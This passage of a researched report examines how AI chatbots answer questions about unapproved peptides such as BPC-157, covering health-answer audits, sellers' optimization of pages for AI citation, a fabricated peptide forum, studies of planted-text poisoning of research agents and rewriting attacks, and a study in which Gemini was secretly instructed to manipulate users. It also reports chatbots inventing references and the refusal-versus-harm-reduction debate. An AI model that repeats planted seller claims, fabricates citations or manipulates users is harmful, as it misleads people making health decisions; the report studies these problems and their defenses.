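The tests described so far each measured one skill, but Nicholas Tiller and colleagues rated whole answers in an audit published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. In February 2025 they put 50 questions to each of five chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* explains that an answer was problematic if it could plausibly steer a layperson toward an ineffective treatment, or cause harm if followed without professional guidance.

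Two experts in each field rated the answers. They found 49.6 percent of the 250 answers problematic, including 19.6 percent highly problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition, closely followed by athletic performance, the two topics nearest to peptides and supplements. Jeukendrup, a sports nutrition researcher who worked on the audit, notes in *When AI gets health questions wrong* that both fields are full of commercial claims and pseudoscience. His explanation is plausible, but the audit did not test it.

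Reports of the audit differ on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. BMJ Group reports that 58 percent of Grok's answers were highly problematic, while ScienceAlert reports that 58 percent were problematic to some degree, compared with 52 percent for ChatGPT. ScienceAlert's version is much more likely to be right. According to both reports, the chatbots performed about equally well overall, so Grok could hardly have given 29 of the 49 highly problematic answers, as BMJ Group's figure would require.

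The form of the question mattered more than the choice of chatbot. Forty of the 49 highly problematic answers came from open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list. A model has little room to go wrong in answering "Does BPC-157 heal tendons?" But "What can I take to heal my tendon faster?" calls for several treatments, and there may not be that many well-tested ones.

The chatbots answered all but two of the 250 questions. Meta AI declined one about anabolic steroids and one about alternative cancer treatments. Answers generally sounded confident and carried few caveats, but answers with caveats could still mislead. The paper criticizes "hedging language that provided false balance between scientific and non-scientific information", in a passage quoted by eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers*. HealthDay's *Study finds AI chatbots can give misleading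 health advice* describes answers that called alternatives to chemotherapy unproven and then suggested acupuncture, herbs and special diets anyway. An answer that calls BPC-157 unproven and then recommends a dosing schedule would have the same fault.

The team wrote the questions to push the chatbots toward misinformation and acknowledges that this may have inflated the result, so the 49.6 percent figure is not an estimate of how often chatbots give bad health advice. That rate depends heavily on what people actually ask. To use made-up numbers, if half of the answers to loaded questions are problematic, a fifth of the answers to neutral questions are, and one real question in ten is loaded, the overall share would be 23 percent.

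Tiller defends the approach by saying that people who already believe in something ask about it in those terms. HealthDay quotes his example of someone who expects raw milk to be good for them. Questions about peptides are probably more loaded than most. Someone who asks "How much BPC-157 should I take for my tendon?" assumes that the drug works and has an established dose.

Tests with less hostile questions have found fewer bad answers. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites a study by Draelos and colleagues of patients' requests for medical advice, in which the share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6 percent for Claude to 43.2 percent for Llama. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, Ying, Zeng and colleagues (2026) put 11 common searches about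 a wrist injury to four newer chatbots. Eight of the 44 answers (18 percent) were inaccurate or misleading, none of them from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. No answer was potentially harmful. The studies defined bad answers differently, so the drop from 50 percent to 18 percent doesn't measure how much chatbots have improved. A common wrist injury is also an easier subject than an unapproved drug, because doctors have standard treatments for it.

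Newer models still had problems with references. No chatbot in the Tiller audit produced a fully accurate reference list. In the rosacea study, ChatGPT-5.2 invented between 18 and 50 percent of its references, and the range for DeepSeek-V3.2 was wider. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70 percent of the questions. Invented references are especially harmful where evidence is weak, because they can make it look as though someone has tested a drug in people.

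What a model mentions may also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), a study of answers about mental health treatments, models named the FDA in 30 percent of answers to clinicians but 13.9 percent of answers to people asking for themselves. The researchers counted references to authorities without checking whether the references were correct, and many of the treatments may not have needed FDA approval. If answers about peptides follow the same pattern, people who inject them will hear less about the peptides' legal status than doctors do.

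The closest thing to a test on peptides is *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), which studies whether text posted by users reaches the answers of AI research tools. Its questions come from Reddit posts about BPC-157, TB-500 and similar compounds, and its grades for the evidence come from Examine.com, a website that reviews supplements. The paper does not test whether the tools describe weak evidence as weak, but researchers could use the same questions and grades to do so by comparing the strength of each answer's wording with the grade.

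Old results can't replace such a test. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), researchers repeated their own mid-2024 experiments on how models weigh advice from people and from algorithms. By January 2026, newer models from the same families behaved noticeably differently. The systems that Peters and Chin-Yee, Polzak's team and Tiller's team tested all date from spring 2025 or earlier, and today's systems may be better or worse at each of the three skills.

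### Good forecasts and bad summaries

Recent forecasting results are much more favorable. The platform Metaculus compares professional human forecasters with AI systems on questions about future events. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson reports that on questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025, the gap was about 20 points.

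Forecasts like these test calibration directly, because the systems have to give probabilities that are then checked against what happens. A system that overstated its certainty would soon lose points. Forecasts also avoid the risk that the answers were in a model's training data. The tie is good evidence that AI systems can express uncertainty about open questions roughly as well as skilled people can, at least when someone asks for a number and scores it.

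The forecasting result is weaker evidence about a chatbot's answer on BPC-157. People built the bots specifically for forecasting, and combining ten of them cancels out some of their individual errors. Their questions also had answers within months, so developers could learn what worked and improve the bots. A person who asks a chatbot about a sore tendon gets a few paragraphs from one model, and nobody scores the answer.

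The forecasting result and the poor results on summaries can both be right, because they measure different things. A model might give a sensible probability when asked for one and still write "BPC-157 improves tendon healing" in a summary. If so, developers could make real progress by training models to express uncertainty in ordinary answers as well as they already can in numbers. But the forecasting bots of 2026 are much newer than the models in most of the other tests, so the difference may just reflect a year or more of progress.

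Users can draw on the forecasting skill by asking for the probability of a specific result. "Will the hamstring trial of BPC-157 report a significant benefit over placebo?" is a better question to forecast than "Does BPC-157 work?" because it will have a definite answer if the researchers finish the trial and publish it. An AI that said 15 percent would tell the user more than one that said "promising but unproven". Nobody has yet checked how well such systems forecast the results of gray-market peptide trials, and so few are under way that it will be years before anyone can.

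## How sellers' text reaches AI answers

A language model that handles uncertainty well can still give a poor answer about BPC-157 if most of the text it uses comes from people selling the drug. Sellers' text can reach an answer through training data, which is the text a model learns from, or through retrieval, in which an AI system searches for pages and uses them to write its answer.

### Training and retrieval

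During training, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. If pages that mention BPC-157 usually go on to mention faster healing, the model will tend to do the same, whoever wrote those pages. The model generally can't trace a claim back to a page, so it can't tell the user when the claim came from a seller.

A small amount of text may be enough to change an AI's answers. Daniel Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that replacing 0.001 percent of a model's training text with medical misinformation made it more likely to repeat medical errors, while its scores on standard tests stayed about the same. They used outright falsehoods and fairly small models, so we can't tell from their experiment how much ordinary marketing has affected the chatbots people use.

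Retrieval happens when someone asks a question. The system usually rewrites the question as one or more searches, gets a ranked list of pages, and passes text from the top ones to the model. The model then writes an answer and links to some of those pages, so a page a seller published last week can affect an answer today.

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity commercial questions every day for 90 days, then repeated the questions in a way that revealed which pages each search had found. ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had found. But no page supported 46 percent of its brand mentions, so those names probably came from training. Brand names also changed how models ranked products whose listed facts were identical.

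The questions were about home internet and business software, and ChatGPT ran on a small model, so the figures may not hold for peptides. The business software results are probably more relevant to peptides, because the models had little information about those small vendors and named them consistently only when a search found evidence about them. Most peptide sellers are small too, so they would appear in answers mainly through search.

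### Why peptides are an easy subject to influence

In a 2019 report for the research institute Data & Society, Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described data voids, search terms for which little reliable material exists. Whoever publishes on such a term can fill the search results. There are plenty of papers on BPC-157, so it isn't a data void in the simplest sense, but the papers don't answer the questions people ask. For example, no good study compares BPC-157 with TB-500 for a sore tendon. Sellers have an obvious reason to publish a page on that question anyway, while few scientists would write one just to say that the evidence is missing.

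Chen and Koudas found that AI systems more often cited pages whose title and paragraphs closely matched the questions than other pages on the same website. A company that publishes a separate page for every question probably has an advantage over a reviewer who wrote one long article.

The amount of commercial text is growing quickly. IT Brief New Zealand's *Unapproved peptide ads surge across online platforms* (2026) reports that LegitScript, which sells monitoring of online drug sales, found about four times as many ads for problematic peptides in 2024 as in 2023, with BPC-157 among the most common products. AI also makes such pages easier to write. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search tools, and detection software classified about 16 percent of the cited pages as AI-generated. Such pages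 aren't always wrong, and the software makes mistakes, but one company can now fill a gap in the available information that once took a staff of writers to fill.

Commercial pages are prominent in Google's answers even to ordinary health questions. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) compared AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, with the top five ordinary results for 3,611 questions. The summaries relied more on commercial health publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on academic and government sites. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) examined 1,508 searches about baby care and pregnancy. It found that Featured Snippets, an older feature that copies text from a web page, linked to commercial sources more often than the AI summaries did.

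### What 5WPR counted

The best available count of the websites AI answers cite about peptides comes from 5WPR, a public relations agency. For its *Peptides AI Visibility Index 2026* (2026), staff ran each of 48 prompts three times on ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Claude on September 10. The systems returned 558 answers, 555 of them with a record of the sources found. The table lists the websites cited in the most answers.

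| Website | Answers citing it | Share of 555 | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| formblends.com | 182 | 32.8% | A seller |
| fda.gov | 104 | 18.7% | US government |
| healingmaps.com | 98 | 17.7% | Not identified |
| mypeptidematch.com | 94 | 16.9% | Not identified |
| peptidedeck.com | 65 | 11.7% | Not identified |
| reddit.com | 65 | 11.7% | Discussion site; users write the posts |
| forbes.com | 63 | 11.4% | Business publisher |
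| PubMed Central | 59 | 10.6% | US government archive of journal articles |
| peptidesexplorer.com | 55 | 9.9% | Not identified |
| peptideclinicfinder.com | 53 | 9.5% | Not identified |
| peptidepedia.org | 50 | 9.0% | Not identified |
| innerbody.com | 47 | 8.5% | Not identified |

The systems cited one seller more than three times as often as the archive that holds much of the research. 5WPR does not identify the owners of the seven sites marked in the table. Some of the names suggest businesses that send customers to clinics, but names aren't evidence of ownership, so we can't add these sites to the sellers' share.

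5WPR sells "AI Visibility Audits" and does publicity work for peptide clinics, so it benefits when clinics worry about being missing from AI answers. But it published its prompts and totals, so someone with no stake in the result can repeat the count.

The prompts also favored commercial pages. By a rough count, 22 of the 48 asked about clinics, pharmacies or other providers, such as "best GLP-1 clinic near me", and a seller's page is a reasonable source for some of those. Only six mentioned BPC-157. 5WPR combines the citation totals for all the prompts, so they don't show how often FormBlends appeared when the question was "does BPC-157 actually work". The 555 answers aren't independent, because they came from the same 48 prompts. A site that did well on 16 of those prompts could appear in a third of the answers.

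A system can cite a page without endorsing it. It might cite FormBlends for a price, or for its statement that nobody has completed the relevant trials. The cited page may not even support the sentence it's cited for. Agnoli and colleagues estimated that cited pages supported only 56.7 percent of the statements with citations in Google's summaries.

5WPR's separate count of brand names is much less reliable. It ranks a brand called "Overview" fifth, although only Gemini used the word, probably as a heading. It also records BPC-157 as named in only one of 12 answers to "is BPC-157 safe", which is hard to believe.

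### Reddit posts and an apparently fabricated forum

Answer-engine optimization means publishing text so that AI systems will cite it or name a brand. In June 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, said peptide and hormone companies were using the forum for this purpose, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. The moderators banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormones and moved the discussion to weekly threads, TechSpot reports.

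Moderators are well placed to recognize disguised advertising, but they can't see whether it changed anyone's chatbot answer. PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* notes that genuine interest in peptides had grown at the same time, so the moderators' ban restricts ordinary users as well as sellers.

Other promoters may have built a whole forum. In *The sloppification of peptides*, Stanley (2026) examined CompoundTalk, a self-described community for reviewing peptide suppliers. With help from Claude, he found that 985 threads were dated before the site's address was registered and that every thread had exactly five posts. An archive imported from an older forum could explain the dates, but real conversations don't all stop after five posts. Stanley concluded that machines had written the posts, and an AI-detection tool supported that conclusion.

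CompoundTalk also linked to PeptideMeter, a supposedly independent testing company. Someone had registered the two web addresses 13 minutes apart through the same registrar. An AI that counted websites would have treated the sites as two sources.

Stanley thinks the forum CompoundTalk was written for machines to read, partly because it explicitly welcomed AI crawlers in its instructions for automated visitors. This is weak evidence by itself, since plenty of honest sites want AI systems to find them. The forum also sold promotional packages to peptide suppliers, which gives it a plausible motive. Stanley didn't show that CompoundTalk had affected any AI answer, and it isn't among the 12 most-cited sites in 5WPR's count a month later.

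### Sellers' pages written as fact-checks

FormBlends has published its own guide to the practice, *AEO & SEO for Peptide/GLP-1 Content*, under a banner with a "Shop Now" link. FormBlends tells publishers to begin each section with a direct answer and to write passages of 40 to 80 words that an AI can extract whole. It also recommends at least ten citations to peer-reviewed work per 2,000 words and a set of machine-readable questions and answers. It says "the goal isn't to game any system", and some of its advice is good, including that publishers should be open about gaps in the evidence for peptides such as BPC-157.

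The technical advice may not work. Chen and Koudas found that pages with a question-and-answer block got about 18 percent more citations when they compared pages across websites, but the advantage disappeared when they compared pages within the same website, probably because sites that are popular for other reasons also tend to use such blocks. The guide may be more accurate about brands. It says the number of people searching for a brand is the best predictor of AI citations, with a correlation of 0.334, though that would account for only about 11 percent of the variation.

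FormBlends' fact-checks of TikTok videos follow the same approach. *@tailongevity's BPC-157 healing claims, fact-checked* examines a video that calls the peptide a "game changer". Its verdict is mostly sober. It notes that nobody has completed randomized trials in people for the uses in the video, cites real papers, and warns against taking dosing advice by private message.

The page also wrongly says that all the favorable results come from animals, omitting Edwin Lee's small studies of patients. It repeatedly describes the evidence "as of 2024" while citing papers from 2025. Under the heading "Direct answer", it says that "BPC-157 is best used to compare access, oversight, pricing", which looks like a filled-in template that nobody read. The page says it is meant to give "AI retrieval systems" a concise verdict, and it ends by inviting readers interested in peptide therapy to take a free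 assessment.

Other fact-checks had no claims to check. In one FormBlends review, the reviewer admits being unable to view the video. FormBlends' *@vidabasada's BPC-157 claims need a reality check* reports that the video's transcript contained no identifiable medical claims. These pages still give search engines more results about BPC-157.

An AI would do little harm by using the sober page for a basic fact. The risk is that a user follows the link, trusts the company because its fact-check was sensible, and starts the assessment. Accurate text can be good advertising, so checking each sentence for accuracy won't reveal that a page exists to sell something.

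### How models choose between conflicting sources

Language models distinguish between kinds of source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 downloadable models pairs of conflicting claims about invented people, places and products, and said where each claim came from. Most of the models favored government sources over newspapers, and favored both over individuals and social media accounts.

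Repetition reversed the models' preference for the government source. When two social media accounts gave the same fact in separate tables, all 13 models chose it over the government's. They did the same when both tables came from one account, so they weren't responding to independent agreement. When the researchers put the fact in a single table that named both accounts, the models mostly stayed with the government source. A company that repeats a claim on 50 web pages could benefit in the same way, although the experiment used small tables, forced choices and models that were already dated.

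Text that someone plants on a public page can also reach AI answers. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* describes a simulation with 460 questions about supplements, in which researchers added a mention of an invented compound to search results without posting anything online. The research tool found the planted text for 21.5 percent of the questions and mentioned the compound in 10 percent of its reports. It repeated the text almost half the time when it found it, so most of the protection came from not finding it. Exposure may vary greatly between products. On a different set of questions, pages that users can write on made up 12.1 percent of the citations from Google's research tool and 0.4 percent of those from OpenAI's.

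Rewriting a page can influence an AI's answer without adding anything false. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, tested seven rewriting methods on five models, and the attacks succeeded about half the time when no defense was used. But Chen and Koudas point to a benchmark in which most such methods did nothing or backfired, while ordinary search optimization still worked. Many experiments also give the model a fixed set of pages, whereas outside the laboratory a seller's page must first compete with others to be found.

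### Defenses and what they cost

The simplest defense is to leave out sellers' pages when the user asks whether a drug works. This would remove FormBlends from an answer about tendons, but the system has to know who the sellers are, and CompoundTalk did not look like one. A strict rule would also remove Eli Lilly's reports on retatrutide, although Lilly ran the trials. An AI could instead follow a seller's references to the original studies without using the seller's page as evidence. It would still need sellers' pages if the user asked which clinics sell BPC-157.

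Blocking forums is easier, because there are only a few big ones. In the poisoning study, blocking them lowered the average quality score of one tool's reports only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but the researchers warn that this score barely reflects which sources a report uses. Losing forums could be serious for BPC-157, since they hold many of the only public accounts of what happened to people who injected it for months. Blocking a page also doesn't remove anything the model learned in training.

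An AI could weight sources by type, ranking journals and government agencies above forums and shops. This is easy and usually sensible, but a journal article may be by someone who holds a patent, as in Zagreb, and a government page can reflect a political decision. The FDA's reviewers and HHS disagreed about the safety of several peptides, and an AI that simply trusted government sources couldn't choose between them. An AI should give more weight to the FDA's review because the reviewers searched for the human studies and described them.

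Tracing each claim to its original study deals with the problem more directly. It would have caught the mistaken patient count for the Tijuana trial, for example. But it takes more searches, and some papers are behind paywalls. The AI also has to judge the study once it finds it. Agnoli and colleagues found that summaries whose statements matched their sources more closely were no more accurate.

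An AI could correct for repetition by counting research groups instead of pages. Suppose ten web pages say that BPC-157 speeds tendon healing, nine of them rely on one review, and the review relies on four rat experiments, three from Zagreb and one from Taiwan. The ten pages represent two research groups. The AI would need to check the papers' authors as well as their institutions, because many of Sikiric's former students still work with him.

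Schuster and colleagues' results suggest that merging repeated claims before the model reads them could help a lot, though they caution that this is harder with real web pages than with their tables. Telling models to ignore repetition usually wasn't enough. Extra training plus an instruction to consider credibility cut the effect of repetition by up to 79 percent in one small model.

Developers can also train a filter to recognize optimized text. Li and colleagues' version reduced the success of rewriting attacks from 50 to 6 percent, while the models still used legitimate pages 94 percent as much as before. This loss of legitimate pages matters because clear writing, statistics and references are signs of good medical pages as well as optimized ones. The filter also doesn't detect who profits, so a seller who writes plainly and repeats a claim across many pages could still pass.

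An AI can disclose a source's financial interest in one sentence, such as "This summary comes from a company that sells peptide treatments." It must also mention that the main researcher has held patents on BPC-157, because disclosing only the sellers' interests would make academic papers look more independent than they are. Disclosure can also mislead users if they dismiss a true statement because a seller made it. When the AI can't find out who owns a site, it should say so and look for the same claim elsewhere.

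A system could also warn users when its search finds hardly any independent pages. Google has put a similar banner on low-quality search results, but *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) estimated that in the first of three rounds of searches, the banner appeared on only 2 percent of the results pages that seemed to warrant it. In the third round it didn't appear at all. People would learn to ignore warnings if they saw too many, but a question about BPC-157 for a torn tendon is a good place for one. The AI could say that most of the pages it found came from companies selling the drug, and then describe the few studies in people.

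## What people do with warnings, refusals and detailed answers

How an AI should answer questions about BPC-157 depends partly on what people do after it warns them off, declines to help or answers in detail. A refusal works well if the person drops the idea, but badly if they copy a dose from a seller's chat group instead. Researchers have measured some of this behavior, but mostly with other substances, and often by asking people how they feel instead of observing what they do.

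### How many peptide users ask an AI

The telehealth company Sunlight surveyed 1,000 US peptide users in 2026, and 75.5 percent said they had asked ChatGPT or another AI tool for dosing or mixing instructions. In the press release with this figure, carried by Chain Drug Review's *Buying outside the pharmacy*, Sunlight doesn't explain how it found the participants. Sunlight sells supervised weight-loss care, so it benefits when a survey shows bad results for people who buy on their own.

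A bigger problem is that the survey covered GLP-1 weight-loss drugs, including prescription ones, as well as peptides such as BPC-157, according to EMARKETER's *1 in 7 peptide users buy from social media sellers*. Sixty-two percent of participants had bought from a doctor or another licensed provider, and 30 percent from an online retailer or a research-chemical website. Someone who asks ChatGPT about prescribed semaglutide can check the answer against the leaflet, but BPC-157 has no leaflet. The survey makes it likely that many people ask AI systems about injections, but it doesn't show how many gray-market buyers do.

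Among participants who had told their doctor about their peptides, 78.8 percent had also asked an AI about dosing. If that figure is right, many people use chatbots alongside a doctor. But Emily Hughes of the NZ Drug Foundation told Madden-Smith that some users turn to online advice because they don't feel comfortable telling their health provider. Both could be true, since people with a prescription have less reason to hide their use from a doctor.

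The New Zealand woman who compared AI to "having a doctor in your phone" also tells her friends to use it. She told the chatbot the size of her vial and that she had sterile water, and asked it to "write me up a protocol". She didn't ask whether the peptide worked, so a chatbot that answered only what she asked would not have mentioned the evidence.

SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* describes an independent, nationally representative survey of 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026, in which 32 percent had used AI for health information in the past year. The health research organization KFF, which designed the poll, found that younger adults were more likely than older ones to do so and then not follow up with a doctor. Among the people who used AI this way, 19 percent cited the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason and 18 percent cited having no regular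 provider, so telling people with these problems to ask their doctor doesn't help much.

In the survey *Public knowledge, attitudes, and perceptions of the use of ChatGPT for self-diagnosis*, 51.4 percent of participants often or always used ChatGPT for advice on vitamins or dietary supplements, and 40.5 percent did so for weight-loss products. These weren't peptide users either, but the results suggest that a question about BPC-157 is similar to what many people already ask.

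### What happens when people try to inject

C. Michael White, a pharmacist at the University of Connecticut, and his colleagues gave a vial of semaglutide powder to each of ten college students aged 20 and ten adults in their 60s. The participants had to dissolve the powder, draw up a dose and inject a mannequin. Beforehand, they could research the task on the internet or with AI and take notes. White describes the study, which appeared in *Public Health Reports*, in Katie Couric Media's *DIY Peptide Injections Are Risky, Especially When Self-Administered*.

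On average, both age groups did fewer than half of the steps correctly. Some people picked a liquid that was expired or cloudy or had particles in it. Many struggled to work out how much liquid to add and how much of the mixture to draw up, and many didn't sterilize the vial or the skin. Half had trouble with the needle's safety features and with disposal. Because that figure comes from only 20 people, the true share could be anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent.

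Most participants were somewhat confident after their research. The older adults lost confidence after struggling through the task, but the students still felt somewhat confident that they would do it right next time. An AI therefore shouldn't take a user's word that they know how to inject.

White thinks people would make similar errors with other peptides, which is reasonable because BPC-157 also comes as a powder that the buyer has to dissolve. But the participants hadn't decided to inject themselves, and someone who had might prepare more carefully. The team also counted mistakes, not infections.

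This study doesn't show whether refusals make people safer, because White describes no comparison group that had to manage without the internet and AI. Such a group might have done even worse, or reading about the procedure might only have made people more confident. A harm reducer could still cite the study as evidence that people left to work it out for themselves make dangerous mistakes, and someone who wants an AI to decline could reply that these people were free to ask an AI and made the mistakes anyway. Written instructions also can't notice an air bubble in the syringe and point to it, as a nurse can.

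### Whether warnings change anything

Most chatbots already display a standing warning such as "AI can make mistakes", and many add advice to see a professional. Among the 35,055 answers about mental health treatment in *Curbside Chatbots*, 85 percent recommended consulting a professional, rising to 95 percent when the question came from a patient or caregiver. Only 11 percent said the model wasn't qualified to give medical advice. When advice appears in nearly every answer, a user can't infer from it that BPC-157 is a riskier subject than a sleep routine.

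There is weak evidence that people don't pay much attention to disclaimers. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), an exploratory study by a high-school student, 52 people rated short passages of advice that carried a small disclaimer, a bold one, a banner at the top or none. The placement made no statistically significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. But people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the bold one, so it isn't clear what the ratings measured. Some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more because of it, which is the more useful observation.

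Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, ran a much better experiment with 500 US adults. One group saw only the usual one-line warning at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The others first read a set of cards, each describing a risk of language models with an example of a bad health answer. Some sets focused on health risks, and some also explained how the models work. Everyone then read the same five health conversations and answered questions about trust.

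The cards reduced trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a moderate effect (0.45 standard deviations, confidence interval 0.24 to 0.66). A randomly chosen person who had seen the cards would trust AI less than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 62 percent of the time. Cards about health reduced trust more than general ones. Explaining how the models work made no clear difference.

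The team had also predicted that the cards would make people more confident about deciding when to rely on an AI, but confidence was 3.97 without the cards and 3.85 with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Lower trust is an improvement only if people trust bad answers in particular less. Otherwise, a warning about chatbots might lead someone to dismiss the correct statement that no published controlled trial has tested BPC-157 on people with torn tendons.

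These cards would also be hard to use in practice. Participants had to wait five seconds on each card and rate its importance, and few people with a question about their shoulder would put up with that. Because every group saw at least the standard line, the experiment can't show whether that line has any effect.

A warning inside the answer may work better than one about AI in general. Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine (*"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, 2024). When the AI's answers began with first-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but..."), people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

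This is awkward for BPC-157 because the accurate statement, "nobody knows," is impersonal. An AI could make it personal and keep it accurate by saying, "I can't tell you whether this will help your tendon, because nobody has properly tested it." We can only guess whether that would change what people do. Kim's questions had known answers, so people could do better by rejecting wrong ones, but a person deciding about BPC-157 has to act without an answer.

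Adding references to an answer can weaken its warning. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people check chatbots' answers, cites one experiment in which access to sources may have helped people spot wrong answers, and another in which citations raised trust even when they only weakly supported the answer. An answer on BPC-157 that cites eight rat papers might therefore persuade people more than one that cites two, even though both include a warning that the human evidence is very poor.

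Warnings seem to work better when they also tell people what they can do. Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers, which found that messages using fear were generally effective, and more so when they explained how to respond to the danger. This favors an answer that advises against BPC-157 and offers to talk through exercises for the tendon over one that only lists the dangers. The meta-analysis wasn't about AI, so this is an extrapolation.

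### Chatbots compared with web search

People who don't get an answer from a chatbot can search the web, so it matters which of the two leads to better decisions. Zhou's team asked people only which one they felt comfortable using. The risk cards moved people from chatbots toward search for medical questions and help with a condition such as arthritis, but not for companionship. Comfort is a poor guide to which is better for making decisions, since a person can feel comfortable on a seller's website.

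Sofia Eleni Spatharioti and colleagues compared people's decisions about ordinary products, not health, in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023). They randomly assigned people to research and compare products with either an AI search tool or a traditional search engine. People using the AI finished faster, and when its information was right, their choices were about as accurate as the other group's. When it was wrong, they relied on it too much. Highlighting the doubtful parts in color helped them catch more of the errors.

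If the same holds for peptides, a chatbot would do no more harm than a search engine as long as its answer was sound, and would do worse when it repeated a seller's claim as fact. But someone searching for BPC-157 would be reading the sellers' pages directly, so search isn't a neutral alternative.

### Choosing between invented supplements

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Google's Gemini 3 Pro could change what people believe and do when instructed to. The Google DeepMind team ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India.

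In the health studies, participants chose a concern (sleep, digestion or inflammation) and read about two made-up supplements. One worked better but had more side effects, and the other was milder and less reliable. Participants marked their preference on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards with invented focus-group reviews that all favored one supplement or criticized the other. The rest chatted for at least five exchanges with Gemini, which the researchers had secretly instructed to promote one supplement. For half of these participants, they had also told Gemini to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. For the other half, they had not told it to manipulate and had explicitly told it not to deceive.

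Everyone marked their preference again. They could also give up some or all of their bonus payment for a trial of the supplement, from three days' supply for 20 percent of the bonus to seven days' supply for all of it, and could ask to consult a health advisor.

Gemini influenced people less on health than on policy or finance. People who talked to the version instructed to manipulate them were more likely to switch supplements than people in the other two groups. The version with a hidden goal but no manipulative instructions was no better than the cards at getting people to switch, and significantly worse at strengthening an existing preference. Neither version significantly changed how many people paid for a trial or asked for an advisor.

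Chatbots may still be able to sell supplements. The comparison was with one-sided reviews, which are persuasive themselves, and the team found that their cards worked unusually well in the health studies. A seller could also build a livelier chatbot than Gemini, which participants found more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to its instructions.

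The study applies most to a chatbot on a peptide seller's website, where the company writes the instructions, and much less to an assistant with no stake in the sale. But Akbulut and colleagues offered people something to buy, which is closer to a real decision than a trust rating. In their health studies, people changed their stated preferences without clearly changing what they paid for, which is a reason for caution about the other experiments.

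### What happens after an AI declines

None of these studies followed people after an AI declined a question about peptides, so none directly shows whether it should. White's study is the most relevant to help with mixing and injecting, and Kim's to how an AI should express doubt. Tim Piatkowski describes doctors, not AIs, who end the conversation by saying "stop." His account comes from people who later sought his help, and those who took the doctor's advice had no reason to do so.

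AI companies could quickly learn from their own records how often people respond to a refusal by rephrasing the question, claiming to be doing laboratory research, asking about treatments for the injury instead, or leaving. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out that conversation records show what users say next and mostly not what they decide. A person who leaves may have given up on BPC-157 or may have gone to Reddit to look for answers.

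Answering the question properly would take a randomized trial. Researchers could recruit people who are considering an injectable peptide and people who already inject one, and randomize the two groups separately, because the same answer may help one and harm the other. Each participant would get a chatbot that did one of three things when asked about preparation or dose:

- decline and say no more about the peptide
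- advise against use, give the reasons and offer to discuss the injury
- do the same, then cover warning signs, sterile equipment and where to find a person who can help, without giving a dose

After three months, the researchers would ask participants whether they had injected, where they got their instructions, and whether they had seen a doctor. They should count everyone in the group they started in, including people who went to another chatbot, because what people find elsewhere after a refusal is part of the refusal's effect. They would also have to follow up with people who dropped out, because those annoyed by a refusal may be the most likely to quit the study.

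If 40 percent of undecided people would inject after a bare refusal, the trial would need about 360 undecided people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 30 percent. Measuring infections would take far more people because infections are rarer. If 2 percent of users developed an abscess, detecting a drop to 1 percent would require about 2,300 users per group. A first trial would therefore have to measure behavior instead, such as whether people cleaned the vial.

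The trial has to measure both how many people inject and how safely they do it, because an answer could make injecting safer but also more common. If the third kind of answer led 25 percent more people to inject, it would have to cut the average risk per person by 20 percent to keep the total harm the same.

An ethics board would probably not let researchers give people an unapproved drug. Researchers could still test detailed instructions by repeating White's experiment with a harmless powder and a mannequin, and randomly assigning people to use a chatbot that explains each step, a chatbot that declines, or the web alone. This would take an afternoon per participant and show whether step-by-step help from an AI reduces mistakes or only makes people more confident.

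## What developers ask of their models, and two worked answers

Even before such a trial is done, AI companies can tell their models how to answer. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents on how they want their models to behave. The rules are general, so applying them to questions about BPC-157 takes some interpretation.

### OpenAI's Model Spec and usage policies

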